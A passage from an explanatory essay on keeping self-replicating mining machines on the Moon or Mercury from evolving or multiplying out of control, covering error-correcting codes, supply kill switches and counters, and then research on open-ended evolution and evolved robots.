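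## Engineering that prevents evolution and runaway growth

Rules against evolving replicators are useful only if engineers can build machines that keep to them. Ellery and Eiben made a detailed proposal for doing so with the lunar machine that has printed motors and vacuum tubes. They borrowed the approach from the Royal Navy, which learned in the Falklands War to protect its ships with several layers of air defence. Their layers for a replicator are:

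1. One central factory builds every machine.
2. Earth supplies the sodium and chlorine.
3. A single site on the Moon supplies the tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium.
4. The machines' neural circuits cannot learn.
5. Their radios can receive but not transmit.
6. Error-correcting codes protect the instruction file. Such a code adds redundant data, so that a machine can find and repair copying errors.

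Central manufacture and control of supplies limit the number of machines, and the circuits, radios and codes restrict how much they can change.

### One factory for every machine

When a central factory makes all the robots, no robot can build another, so the population grows only as fast as the factory produces them. People can inspect each robot before it leaves and can stop all production by closing that one site.

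Ellery and Eiben call this their most aggressive measure and reject it as impractical, because it gives up most of what makes self-replication attractive. A factory making 100 robots a year would need 16,000 years to build the 1.6 million machines that the replicators in the Mercury example reach in 14 years.

The measure could also fail. A factory on Mercury would need robots that can mine, refine, print and assemble, even just to keep the factory in repair. Those are most of the abilities a replicator needs, so if the robots also obtained the factory's plans, they might be able to build a second one.

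### Withholding salt and metal

Ellery and Eiben keep a weaker form of central control, in which the machines copy themselves but need a few ingredients supplied from outside. Withholding an ingredient stops them from reproducing, so the supply acts as a kill switch. Freitas and Merkle call such ingredients "vitamins", after the substances that animals need but can't make.

Salt is the vitamin that people on Earth would control. Without it, the lunar machine can't make clear glass, silicone oil, some of its sensors or one of its two kinds of magnet. It also can't renew the graphite electrode and the molten bath that strip oxygen from metal ores. The four metals from the lunar site go into tool steel, the other kind of magnet, the hot cathodes and the light-sensitive parts. A machine that ran out of either salt or these metals could keep working for a while, but it couldn't build a complete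 copy.

Ellery puts the price of landing a kilogram on the Moon at $2 million, so delivering one kilogram of salt for each of 1.6 million machines would cost $3.2 trillion. The metals avoid that shipping cost but still have to reach every machine, and Ellery and Eiben warn that a central depot becomes a traffic bottleneck as the population grows. If Mercury were full of machines that lasted ten years on average, one depot would have to hand out about 2,700 kits of metal every second.

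Recycling weakens both switches. Ellery and Eiben's chemistry includes loops that recover sodium and chlorine, and the better these loops work, the longer a colony can run without a delivery. Scavengers could also reuse the metal in wrecks, so cutting off the metal supply would limit the number of machines but wouldn't stop the population from replacing itself and evolving. A shortage would also favour variants that needed less.

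### The switches on Mercury

Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the salt switch, which relies on the Moon's shortage of sodium and chlorine, would not work on Mars. Nittler, Chabot and colleagues report in *The Chemical Composition of Mercury* (2017) that Mercury's surface has about as much of both elements as Mars's, and at least about ten times as much as the Moon's.

MESSENGER's gamma-ray measurements show more exactly how easily machines could find sodium and chlorine on Mercury. *Enhanced sodium abundance in Mercury's north polar region* (Peplowski, Evans and colleagues, 2013) puts sodium at about 2.6 per cent by weight near the equator and about 5 per cent in the far north. *Chlorine on the Surface of Mercury* (Evans, 2015) puts chlorine at only about 0.14 per cent across the northern hemisphere. There is about three times more near the north pole, and rock salt is one of the minerals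 that might hold it.

A 10-tonne machine has to dig up at least 10 tonnes of rock to copy itself. Even average rock would give it 14 kilograms of chlorine and more than 260 kilograms of sodium. The richest ground is also near the sunlit ridges and icy craters that make the best landing site. Engineers could leave out the equipment for extracting salt, but the switch would then work only if no variant ever acquired that equipment.

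The metals are harder to judge, because Nittler and colleagues do not list tungsten, nickel, cobalt or selenium among the elements measured. Ellery's lunar source, buried asteroids, may be poorer on Mercury, because asteroids strike it considerably faster and less of their metal may have survived in one place. People could guard a few good deposits, but if Mercury has thousands of small ones, this switch fails too.

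Water might make a better switch, because refining needs its hydrogen, and Nittler and colleagues report hydrogen only in the shadowed polar craters. Machines elsewhere on the planet would depend on deliveries from a few small areas that people could control. But this works only if the first colony lands away from the ice, on ground where machines would be much harder to keep running.

### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

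Biologists have built kill switches of this kind into living cells and measured how often the cells escape. Freitas and Merkle describe a gut bacterium that can't make thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA. It survives in the gut, where thymidine is available, but dies within 72 hours outside. But thymidine also occurs elsewhere in nature, so an escaped cell might find some.

In 2015 two American groups closed that loophole in the bacterium *E. coli*. They redesigned essential proteins to work only if they contain a synthetic amino acid that no organism makes. Alexis Rovner and colleagues at Yale found no escapees among about 100 billion cells. Daniel Mandell and colleagues at Harvard also found none, in a test that could detect about two escapees per trillion cells.

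If machines escaped at a rate of two per trillion, a colony of 1.6 million would have roughly one chance in 300,000 of producing an escapee, while a full planet would probably produce one or two. Nobody knows whether machines would do as well as the bacteria, but the comparison suggests what makes a good vitamin. The bacteria depend on a complicated molecule that their surroundings don't contain and that they couldn't gain the ability to make through a few mutations. Salt on Mercury meets neither condition. A memory chip from Earth would meet both, but every copy would need an imported chip.

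In 2021 Aditya Kunjapur and colleagues reported a test of whether the dependence lasts. They grew one of these strains for 100 days while reducing its supply of the synthetic amino acid. No cell escaped the dependence, but the bacteria evolved to grow normally on a tenth of the original amount. Machines under the same pressure might come to need only a tenth of a chip's worth of memory, or a tenth of the tungsten, and a ration meant for a thousand machines would then support ten thousand.

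### Circuits that cannot learn and radios that cannot transmit

The lunar machine's printed neural networks learn by adjusting their weights, which are the strengths of the connections within them. Ellery and Eiben would train the networks on Earth and then fix the weights so that a machine's behavior doesn't change over its lifetime.

Ellery and Eiben admit that this creates a "quandary". Printed parts vary slightly, so each new circuit needs fine adjustment to behave like the one that engineers tested, but a machine that can adjust its own weights can learn. The number of adjustments could be large, since their rough guide to the smallest useful network is a nematode worm with 302 neurons and about 5,000 connections.

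Fixed weights wouldn't stop evolution either, because the weights are stored in the instruction file and a copying error could change one. They would stop a machine from learning during its life and, if it can also write to its file, from passing on what it learned.

The machines' radios can receive instructions but can't transmit, which is meant to stop the machines from joining their circuits into one larger computer. Ellery and Eiben say little more about this layer. Its main drawback is that machines without transmitters can't report faults, so people would have to watch them from orbit. That conflicts with the Foresight guidelines that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, which call for replicating systems to generate audit trails. The ban on transmitting may also be hard to enforce in hardware made from vacuum tubes, because some simple tube receivers transmit if their feedback is set slightly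 too high. Machines can also exchange information without radio, for instance by leaving marks on the ground.

### The chance of a perfect copy

The codes are the layer that acts directly on evolution, and Ellery and Eiben list them first in their final scheme. Longer files and more copies require a better code. The chance of a perfect copy is again F = e^(−RL), where R is the error rate per bit and L is the file length in bits.

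If a file of a billion bits (125 megabytes) is copied with one error per billion bits, the average number of errors per copy, RL, is 1, and only 37 per cent of copies are perfect. At one error per million billion bits (R = 10⁻¹⁵), RL is one millionth, so about one copy in a million contains an error.

Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve the higher of these error rates, and they want the lower one for replicators. They reason that in a population of a million machines, a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ leaves only one chance in a billion of an error. But that is the chance for any particular bit, and the file has a billion bits, so the whole population would contain about one altered file on average.

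In the Mercury example, 1.6 million births would produce one or two altered files, and people might well find and scrap the machines carrying them. Filling the planet would take about 850 billion births and produce about 850,000 altered files. If the altered machines copied themselves as successfully as the others, they would pass on their changes, and about 14 million machines would carry an altered file by the time the planet was full.

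Errors would continue after that. A full planet replaces about 85 billion machines a year, which adds 85,000 altered files. Most changes would do nothing or cause harm, but if one altered file in a million were an improvement, an improved machine would appear about every twelve years. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that on one reading they have slowed evolution rather than halted it, and these numbers support that reading.

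### Three copies and a vote

The simplest way to reduce the error rate is to store three copies of the file. When the machine reads a bit, it compares the copies and uses the majority value, so it misreads the bit only if at least two copies have that bit wrong.

Ellery and Eiben give one wrong bit in a million as a typical error rate for spacecraft communications. If the copier made errors at that rate, an unprotected billion-bit file would pick up about a thousand errors in each copy. With a majority vote on each bit among three versions, and independent errors, the chance of a wrong result would be about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² per bit, or three in a trillion. About three files in a thousand would then contain an error. Ellery and Eiben suggest five versions, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle. Three of the five would have to be wrong on the same bit, so only about one file in 100 million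 would contain an error.

Life uses this method too. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives intense radiation partly because it carries four to ten copies of its genome.

Repeating the file uses a lot of memory, and this machine needs more magnetic rings to hold it. If a ring weighed a milligram, one copy of the file would weigh a tonne, and five copies would weigh half as much as the whole 10-tonne machine.

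### One flipped bit in a Hamming code

A Hamming code corrects errors with less redundancy. The (7,4) version adds three check bits to every four bits of the file, so it needs 1.75 rings for each bit of the file instead of three.

The seven bits sit in numbered positions. The file's bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits go in 1, 2 and 4. The machine chooses each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s:

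- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Suppose the four bits of the file are 1011. Positions 3, 5 and 7 hold 1, 0 and 1, an even number of 1s, so check bit 1 is 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold three 1s, so check bit 2 is 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 hold two 1s, so check bit 4 is 0. The full block is 0110011.

Now a copying error flips position 6, and the block becomes 0110001. When the machine counts again, check 1 still finds an even number of 1s, but checks 2 and 4 find odd numbers. The machine adds the numbers of the failed checks, 2 + 4 = 6, and flips position 6 back. This works because every position belongs to a different combination of groups.

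The code cannot correct two errors in the same block. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the machine flips position 5, which was correct. All three checks now pass, but the four data bits read 0101 instead of 1011. A machine could use the code to detect two errors if it didn't try to repair them. To correct one error and also detect two, the code needs an eighth bit.

At one raw error per million bits, about five files in a thousand would contain an error. This method is nearly as reliable as storing three copies and taking a majority vote, and it uses little more than half the memory.

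### Nested codes

Errors often come in clusters. A worn copying head or a burst of radiation might damage twenty neighbouring bits, which is too many for a single Hamming block to correct. Engineers handle this by nesting one error-correcting code inside another.

Ellery and Eiben point to an error-correction standard for spacecraft. The sender first divides the data into groups of eight bits and adds 32 check groups to every 223. This outer code, called a Reed-Solomon code, can repair any 16 damaged groups among the 255. A group counts as one error whether one of its bits is wrong or all eight, so the code copes well with clusters of errors. The sender then passes the result through an inner code that writes two bits for every one, each depending on the last seven bits. The receiver decodes the inner code first, which removes most of the scattered errors. When that step goes wrong, it tends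 to produce a short run of bad bits, which the outer code can repair.

The pair needs about 2.3 rings for each bit of the file. Designers can make the error rate as low as they like by adding layers. This takes only modest extra resources, because each equal addition divides the error rate by the same factor.

The decoder may be harder to build than the memory. Ellery and Eiben describe a neural circuit that could decode the inner code with 514 artificial neurons, but the working circuit that Ellery's group demonstrated had two neurons.

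### Errors that a code misses

An error-correcting code can only restore the original design, including any flaws. If the engineers put a weak joint in that design, every machine on the planet will have it, and a better code will preserve the fault for longer.

Errors can also enter while a file is being copied. A machine may decode the file and then encode it again, and an error that occurs between those steps becomes part of a valid new file. From then on, the code protects the error along with the rest of the data. Designers can reduce this risk by comparing the new file with the old one before releasing the offspring, though the comparison circuit could itself be faulty.

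Faults in the checker are the most serious. Suppose the description of the checker is a thousandth of the file. Of the 850,000 altered files produced while the planet filled, about 850 would have their error in that part. Most of those errors would be harmless or would disable the machine, but a few might produce a working machine without a checker. Its descendants would copy their files at the raw error rate. They also would not need the decoder or the redundant rings, so at first they might copy themselves slightly faster than machines that still checked.

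Codes can't correct faults that pass from one body to the next while the file stays the same, as when a misaligned robot arm builds misaligned arms. Engineers would have to control those faults by measuring the finished parts. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) describes a small demonstration at MIT in which self-replicating chains of blocks detected wrongly placed blocks and removed them. Blocks suit this kind of correction because each one either belongs in its place or doesn't, whereas a shaft can be wrong by an amount too small for the machine to measure.

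### When errors destroy a lineage

Too many errors can end a lineage altogether. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Suppose machines with the original file place σ times as many copies as machines with altered files. The original design survives only if

σe^(−RL) > 1

If a billion-bit file is copied with an average of one error per billion bits, 37 per cent of copies are perfect, so the original must make more than 2.7 times as many copies as its altered relatives to persist. If its advantage is only 5 per cent, the error rate must be below about one in 20 billion. At higher error rates, the original disappears among its altered descendants, which accumulate further errors.

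Simply leaving out the codes therefore wouldn't produce Sandberg's ecosystem. At the raw rate of one error per million bits, every copy of the first machine would have about a thousand errors, and probably none of them would work. An evolving population needs an error rate below the threshold but well above the 10⁻¹⁵ that would nearly freeze the design. Ellery and Eiben also mention that at high error rates, selection starts to favour files that tolerate errors, even if the machines carrying them copy more slowly. A poor code could thus encourage robustness, which makes later evolution easier.

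Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, uses a related threshold, the accuracy of construction, to explain why nobody has found alien probes in the solar system. He stresses that the probes can decay over generations even if their software never changes. The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, which build proteins, are partly made of protein, so a ribosome that makes mistakes helps to build worse ribosomes. In models of this process, ribosomes below a critical accuracy get worse each generation until the cell can no longer make proteins, while above that accuracy the error rate settles at a steady level.

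For probes, Kowald offers what he calls a toy model. Each generation works 95 per cent as well as its parent, and copying takes longer as the machines get worse:

S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1)

Each generation of probes is lower in quality than the last and takes longer to copy itself. The first copy takes 500 years, and copying stops after 45 generations, when quality has fallen to 10 per cent. If stars are 5 light years apart and the probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years for the next 100. They never get beyond 225 light years.

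Kowald accepts that a better-built probe could avoid this fate but argues that nobody would pay for one. High accuracy slows copying, and the fastest design falls below the accuracy threshold. Builders with limited lives would want results soon and would care too little about distant stars to accept the delay.

This is a weak explanation for an empty galaxy, because it has to hold for every civilisation that ever built probes, and one long-lived or patient exception could fill the galaxy. The model also leaves out selection. If some copies lost 3 per cent of their quality and others 7 per cent, the better ones would copy faster and leave more descendants. Tools also don't have to get worse from one generation to the next. Machinists can make three nearly flat plates truly flat by rubbing them against one another in turn, without a flatter plate to copy. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's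 Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) suggests a different reason for the silence, that the real limits may be the ageing of materials and the difficulty of closing the whole chain of industrial processes.

The decay Kowald describes would also come too late to protect Mercury. The machines in the example fill the planet in 25 generations, when the most distant descendants would still have 28 per cent of the original quality. By his formula, those descendants would take nearly five times as long to copy themselves, about 960 days instead of 200. The planet would fill more slowly than in the example, but it would still fill, perhaps two centuries before the last machines failed.

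### Counting generations

Engineers could end replication sooner by giving each machine a counter that limits it. Ellery and Eiben compare this to the Hayflick limit, the number of times an ordinary human cell can divide before the caps on its chromosomes become too short. They would store several copies of the counter because the limit is critical to safety.

If only the offspring's counter goes down, the first machine can keep making first-generation copies for as long as it works. In a dividing cell, the count falls in both halves. If each copying likewise leaves parent and offspring with a count one lower than the parent had before, a first machine that starts at 20 and all its descendants can never total more than 2²⁰, or about a million.

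A counter also makes up for the main weakness of codes, which make errors rare in each copy but don't limit the number of copies. With both, at R = 10⁻¹⁵, the whole population would produce about one altered file before it stopped growing.

But a counter is harder to protect than the rest of the file, because a code can restore only the parts that should stay the same, and the counter has to change with every copy. If its mechanism stuck once in a billion copies, a population of a million would have about one chance in a thousand of producing a machine with no limit. The other machines would stop copying and wear out, leaving the faulty line without competitors. Built-in sterility has had similar problems in biology. Freitas and Merkle report that "terminator" crops, which seed companies wanted to use to stop modified genes from spreading, had only limited success.

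The counter is of no use if the machines are meant to stay, because once the counters reached zero, nothing would replace the machines that broke down.

### Sending the instructions by radio

A more thorough way to protect the instruction file is to leave it out of the machine. A central computer instead sends out each step as it is needed, and the machines carry it out without storing the plan. Freitas and Merkle call this the broadcast architecture and compare it to a cell, whose nucleus sends copies of its instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. They call it "inherently safe" because no machine can work alone.

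Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech part 3* applies the argument to space, where people on Earth would keep complete genetic control of the replicators because the machines can't reproduce without a signal from Earth. Designers also wouldn't need to plan for inherited mutations, since an error in reception spoils one machine and the next one gets a clean signal.

The amount of data is manageable. At a million bits a second, a transmitter could send the billion-bit file in 17 minutes, and one broadcast would serve every machine that was ready for it. Differences between machines are the bigger problem. A drill on a polar ridge and a drill on a lava plain need different instructions, and so does a machine with a jammed arm. To account for these differences, the central computer would need reports from the machines, but Ellery and Eiben's fifth layer removes their transmitters.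 Satellites would also have to relay the signal to the far side of Mercury, and to the whole planet when it passes behind the Sun.

The broadcast should be a signal that the machines need to keep running, rather than a command to stop, because a machine with a broken receiver can't receive a command. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules of *BattleBots*, a televised contest between fighting robots, which require a robot to cut its power within a second if it loses its control signal. A replicator built on the same principle would stop if its receiver failed.

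Machines that build from broadcast instructions could still evolve in two ways. Faults in a machine's body can pass to the machines it builds, as they can even when each machine carries a perfect instruction file. A machine with enough memory could also record the broadcast and replicate from its own copy, as an ordinary replicator does, so the designers would have to limit each machine's memory.

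### Making every mutation fatal

If some errors are bound to get through, engineers could try to ensure that no altered machine reproduces. Ellery and Eiben suggest a design in which every possible mutation leads to failure. They cite the Avida experiments as evidence that a program can copy itself without being able to evolve.

One way to prevent evolution is to give the machines a description that breaks easily when miscopied. Freitas and Merkle recommend a plain blueprint of this kind, which directly encodes a machine's parts and how they fit together. Von Neumann had advised the opposite, describing the steps for building the machine.

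Proving that a design is brittle enough would be difficult. Freitas and Merkle quote Yudkowsky asking whether anyone has audited the design against likely mutations. A billion-bit file has a billion possible single errors, which engineers might test in simulation, but it also has about 500 million billion possible pairs of errors. Brittleness also conflicts with the tolerance for worn parts that a machine would need on Mercury.

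A checksum avoids that conflict. This is a number the machine calculates from the whole file and compares with a stored value before it builds anything. If the two differ, the machine stops, or in some versions destroys itself. The body can then tolerate worn bearings and thick shafts, even though the machine rejects any error in the file. The Foresight guidelines recommend encryption for the same purpose. With a suitable cipher, one wrong bit in the encrypted file turns the whole blueprint into nonsense, so the error can't produce a slightly different machine for selection to favour.

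Both methods would also need an error-correcting code. At one uncorrected error per billion bits, 63 per cent of offspring would be unable to reproduce, and a machine might use up years of sunlight making sterile copies. Both methods also depend on a part that reads the file and controls whether the machine continues, and that part can develop physical faults. A checksum circuit stuck in the "match" position would let every later error through. Encryption is safer in this respect, because a broken decoder normally produces nonsense rather than allowing the machine to continue. But if a machine kept its decoded blueprint in memory, a copier could duplicate that version and pass on an unencrypted file.

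## What evolution could invent that designers could not

Codes, checksums and counters keep the millionth machine the same as the first. If the first machine suits the ridge where it lands but not the plain a thousand kilometres away, every copy that reaches the plain will be just as poorly suited to it. One practical argument for letting the machines evolve is that they will meet conditions nobody foresaw, far from help, and will need to adapt. Another is that selection produces designs nobody would have thought of.

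### Conditions nobody foresaw

Machines that spread across Mercury would keep settling on ground that no earlier machine had surveyed. Some of that ground would be harder or poorer in metal than the designers expected, and a drill that works in one kind of rock may jam in another.

When one fault affects every machine and people understand it, redesign is much faster than evolution. Engineers could broadcast a corrected drill file, and every machine that received it would build better drills from then on, whereas selection would take thousands of years to spread a drill with a 5 per cent advantage.

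Evolution handles many small local faults better than designers do. On a planet full of machines, no staff of engineers could work out what was going wrong at each site. Selection works without a diagnosis, because the machines that cope with a patch of ground leave more copies there, but many machines fail in the process. A machine can adapt in some ways without inheritance, such as by slowing its drill in hard rock, so evolution matters mainly for changes that a finished machine can't make to itself.

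### Wood

Sandberg used wood as his example for the second half of the case. Wood consists mostly of the walls of dead cells, which form long tubes of cellulose fibre stiffened with lignin. In many trees the same tubes carry water to the leaves and hold up the trunk. An engineer who needed a strong, light beam would be unlikely to start with tubes for carrying water. Trees make wood at air temperature from water, carbon dioxide and a few minerals.

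Trees grow tall largely because they compete for light. Mercury's machines would do the same near the poles, where tall machines would shade the ones behind them. A lineage that could efficiently build tall, light frames from local rock would leave more copies, so a counterpart to wood is one of the more plausible things the ecosystem could produce.

Sandberg expected some of the machines' solutions to inspire others elsewhere in the solar system, but selection on Mercury would favour whatever helped machines copy themselves there, whether or not it was useful anywhere else. Wood evolved because it helped trees, and its usefulness to carpenters is luck. A material suited to a vacuum and fierce sunlight might work very well on the Moon but be useless on Earth.

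His claim that no engineer could have thought of wood is also hard to test, because every engineer has grown up around it. Engineers now make fibre composites that work on a similar principle, but they already had wood as an example.

### Evolution that does not settle

Sandberg's idea requires open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of things instead of settling on a fixed set of designs. If evolution on a planet produced a better drill and then stopped, it would never produce anything like wood.

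Engineers usually use evolution to optimise towards a fixed goal. If they bred drills for speed in basalt, each generation would drill faster until no small change helped. Adaptation can also run out when nobody has set a goal. Machines might adjust to the heat, the rock and one another in ever smaller steps until their designs stopped changing.

Variety alone is not enough either, because copying errors in unused parts of the file could make every machine on the planet unique without changing how any of them works.

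*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) uses a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues that grades novelty by how much an observer's model has to change to account for it. A slightly longer drill would be a variation, which the existing model already allows for. A new species, such as the first scavenger, would be an innovation, which requires changing the model. If solitary machines became colonies that reproduced as units, the observer would need a new kind of model. Sandberg's "shapes unimaginable to human planning" would be at least innovations.

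### How to measure it

*A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, by the computer scientist Alastair Channon, combines several earlier measures into one test for type 1, the continuing appearance of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. Other Tokyo types include the evolution of evolvability and major transitions, such as the one from single cells to bodies. Channon doubts that a self-contained artificial system could reach either of these types without type 1.

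The test starts by choosing a component to follow, which could be a gene, an organism or a species. On Mercury, it might be one entry in the instruction file, such as a particular drill diameter. A component's activity is the length of time it has existed:

aᵢ(t) = the number of time steps up to t at which component i has existed

A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), summed over the components that exist at time t

Researchers first check whether the total, A, keeps growing. This is a weak requirement, because even a population in which nothing changed would meet it as its components got older.

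The second step separates adaptation from luck with a "shadow" population. Whenever a machine is born or dies in the real population, a birth or death also happens in the shadow, but to a machine picked at random. At regular intervals, researchers reset the shadow to match the real population. They then score each component at each time step:

adaptive activity = (1 if it exists in the real population) − (1 if it exists in the shadow)

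A drill diameter scores about zero over time if it survives no better than chance, but builds up a positive score if it keeps surviving in the real population after it has disappeared from the shadow population.

The third step requires that new components with significant scores keep arriving and that both the total and the median adaptive activity keep growing. Channon reports that Stout and Spector tried in 2005 to produce a false pass on this test with random drift, with fixed goals and with goals that changed on a schedule, and that none of their systems passed.

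In the fourth step, researchers raise the system's limits, such as its memory or population, and see whether the most complex individuals become more complex. In the fifth, they measure how fast complexity rises as the limits increase.

*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring a system's potential for change, novelty, complexity and ecology. The method counts only components whose descendants persist for many generations, which avoids building a shadow, a comparison run with random selection, for every system. Channon objects that components can also persist by luck, which the shadow is meant to filter out.

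*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia* points out a deeper problem with such measures, which is that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any that people defined beforehand. For example, a test that counted drill diameters would miss the first machine that got its metal without drilling.

### Where the field stands

According to Channon, Geb is the only self-contained artificial system that has passed the third step, and the only one that anyone has taken through the fourth. Geb is Channon's own simulated world, in which agents with neural networks evolve. The agents soon become so hard to interpret that people can't readily see what has evolved, so the evidence is almost entirely statistical.

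*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still describes most artificial evolutionary systems as reaching a plateau of complexity. There is also no full consensus on how to define open-ended evolution, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), although Channon sees a good degree of agreement about what it looks like.

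De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied Channon's first three steps to 20 runs of a world of simple predators, each lasting two million time steps. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in the other 8. Once they subtracted the shadow, all 20 runs failed, and hardly any significant new components appeared. They judged the curves by eye and tracked only individual traits, so it remains open whether whole species would have scored better.

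*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) shows that novelty and complexity do not always increase together. In its system, patterns of coloured cells compete on a grid. A fixed formula turns each pattern into an effectively random number, and the pattern with the higher number copies itself over the other, with a few errors. Patterns had grown steadily in shorter runs, so the system looked promising.

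Horiguchi and Sayama ran the simulation ten times longer. On grids up to 300 cells wide, new patterns kept appearing with no clear sign of stopping, but they stayed at two or three cells and didn't become more complex. On most of the larger grids, at least half the runs ended with one enormous structure crowding out everything else. It settled at about 65 per cent of the grid, whatever the grid's size.

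Their other experiment is more encouraging for Mercury. When patterns could compete only with neighbours, they grew larger. The number of different patterns was highest when the outcome of about 40 per cent of contests depended on which two patterns met, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no single pattern could beat all the rest. On Mercury, distance would also limit machines to competing with their neighbours, and thieves and scavengers would create contests whose outcome depends on the opponent.

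Earth's biosphere is still the only convincing example of a system that has kept producing inventions, and it is physical rather than software. This may support Sandberg's position, because machines on Mercury could use any physical effect that helped them, while programs can use only the effects that a programmer has put into their world.

### A circuit that used the wrong physics

The classic demonstration dates from 1996, when Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a chip whose wiring a computer can rearrange. He wanted the circuit to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. A computer loaded each of 50 wiring patterns onto the real chip, played the tones, scored how well the output distinguished them and bred the next 50 patterns from the better ones. The circuit worked after a few thousand generations,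 which took two or three weeks.

The circuit needed only about a third of the cells. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them, so they must have influenced their neighbours through some physical side effect. Designers of digital chips work hard to exclude such effects, and no ordinary digital simulator would have modelled them.

The circuit was a real invention but a poor product, because it worked reliably only over a range of about 10 °C and did worse on another part of the same chip. A replicator could not pass on a design like that, because its offspring's circuits would have different quirks. But every generation of a self-copying population tests the design in new bodies, which would weed out anything that depended on one body's quirks. Thompson later evolved more robust circuits in much the same way, by testing each design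 on several chips at different temperatures.

Only the wiring pattern evolved. Thompson supplied the chip, the computer that did the breeding, the tones and the score.

### Robots with evolved bodies

In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack, then at Brandeis University, evolved whole robots in a project called GOLEM. Their simulation started with no parts, and random changes added, removed or altered bars, motors and artificial neurons. It scored each robot by how far it crawled. After several hundred generations, a 3D printer made the bodies of the best robots in plastic, and people fitted the motors and loaded the controllers.

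Some of the robots moved in ways that a designer would have been unlikely to choose. One, a tetrahedron that pushed itself along with a bar, travelled about as far on a real surface as in simulation. Two others covered less than half their simulated distance because their limbs slipped. The printed robots did not reproduce, so all the selection happened in the computer.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, run by five universities, set out to include real robots in the selection. According to Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here*, software breeds designs in simulation and discards the obviously unworkable ones. A machine called RoboFab then prints a skeleton for each promising design, and a robot arm attaches and wires up the "organs". The finished robot tries its task, and its success or failure helps determine which designs breed next.

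Alan Winfield, one of the project's leaders, expected evolution to find solutions "so novel that no human would have thought of them", even in a familiar environment. But people supply all the organs, which are the wheels, processors, light sensors and motors. These are also the hardest parts for Ellery's lunar machine to make. Matt Hale, who was building RoboFab, thought a fully autonomous system that evolved robots for a real task was several decades away.

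### Robots that absorb parts

Lipson, now at Columbia University, has since worked on robots that grow by taking in parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a bar-shaped module called a Truss Link, which weighs 280 grams, stretches from 28 to 43 centimetres and has magnets at both ends. *Science Advances* published the paper in July 2025.

A single link can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined and then folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it two-thirds faster down a slope. In another trial, a robot dropped a link whose battery had run down and replaced it with one it found.

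People did much of this. An operator steered the links from a keyboard, and the team built the ledge and the obstacle that the robot needed in order to fold. The first tetrahedron took 37 attempts, as the team kept adjusting the terrain. Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each with random movements. The flat shape that comes before the tetrahedron appeared in 44 per cent of the runs, but no tetrahedron formed. They argue that longer runs would eventually have produced one.

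Wyder and colleagues argue that open-ended physical adaptation requires robots made from a small set of simple parts, so that any robot can use what it takes from another. Robots on Mercury that scavenged or stole parts would benefit in the same way. The researchers' own robots, built from modules called Truss Links, do not evolve, because they have no instruction file, make no copies and inherit nothing. A population that could only rearrange Truss Links might produce endless new shapes, but it would never produce a new material such as wood.

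### A factory that breeds its own robots

Nitschke and Howard (2021), in *AutoFac*, propose combining these methods in a factory that could work for decades on another planet or in the deep sea. People would give it a mission, such as mining, and an initial stock of materials. It would then repeat a cycle:

1. Sensors survey the surroundings, and the data go into a simulation.
2. The factory evolves robot bodies and controllers in the simulation and builds the best ones.
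3. The robots explore, attempt tasks and bring back data that improve the simulation.
4. The factory recycles old robots into the next generation.

The factory would also work out its own intermediate tasks. If the mission was to find metal, it might discover that it first needed a robot that could climb out of the crater.

Nitschke and Howard place AutoFac between optimisation and open-ended evolution, but closer to the latter, because its robots would have to keep adapting to survive. However, people choose the mission, and the factory evaluates designs against it. A variant that only copied itself would therefore fail in AutoFac, though it would succeed in Sandberg's ecosystem.

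Nobody has built the proposed machines. Nitschke and Howard say that researchers have demonstrated the underlying technologies experimentally, but those demonstrations relied on laboratory staff and purchased parts. They also concede that robots made with the newer printing and folding methods need significant advances before they can cross rough ground reliably.

### Eighty thousand generations

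Evolution needs many generations, and large machines reproduce slowly. For comparison, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment in 1988 with 12 flasks of the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria go through between six and seven generations a day. They passed 80,000 generations in about 2024, and at that rate they should be near 85,000 by late 2026.

At 200 days a generation, machines would need about 44,000 years to reach 80,000 generations. On a full planet, they would need 800,000 years if each machine lasted ten years, because a site would open for a new machine only once a decade.

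A huge population makes up for some of this. Each flask grows from about 5 million cells to about 500 million every day, so the 12 flasks together have produced roughly 70 trillion new cells in 80,000 generations. If Mercury were full of machines and produced 85 billion new ones a year, it would match that total in about 850 years. If the machines' files changed about as often as bacterial genomes, evolution on Mercury would test as many changes in that time as the experiment has in more than three decades. Ellery and Eiben's error-correcting codes would make altered files hundreds of times rarer and lengthen the wait by the same factor.

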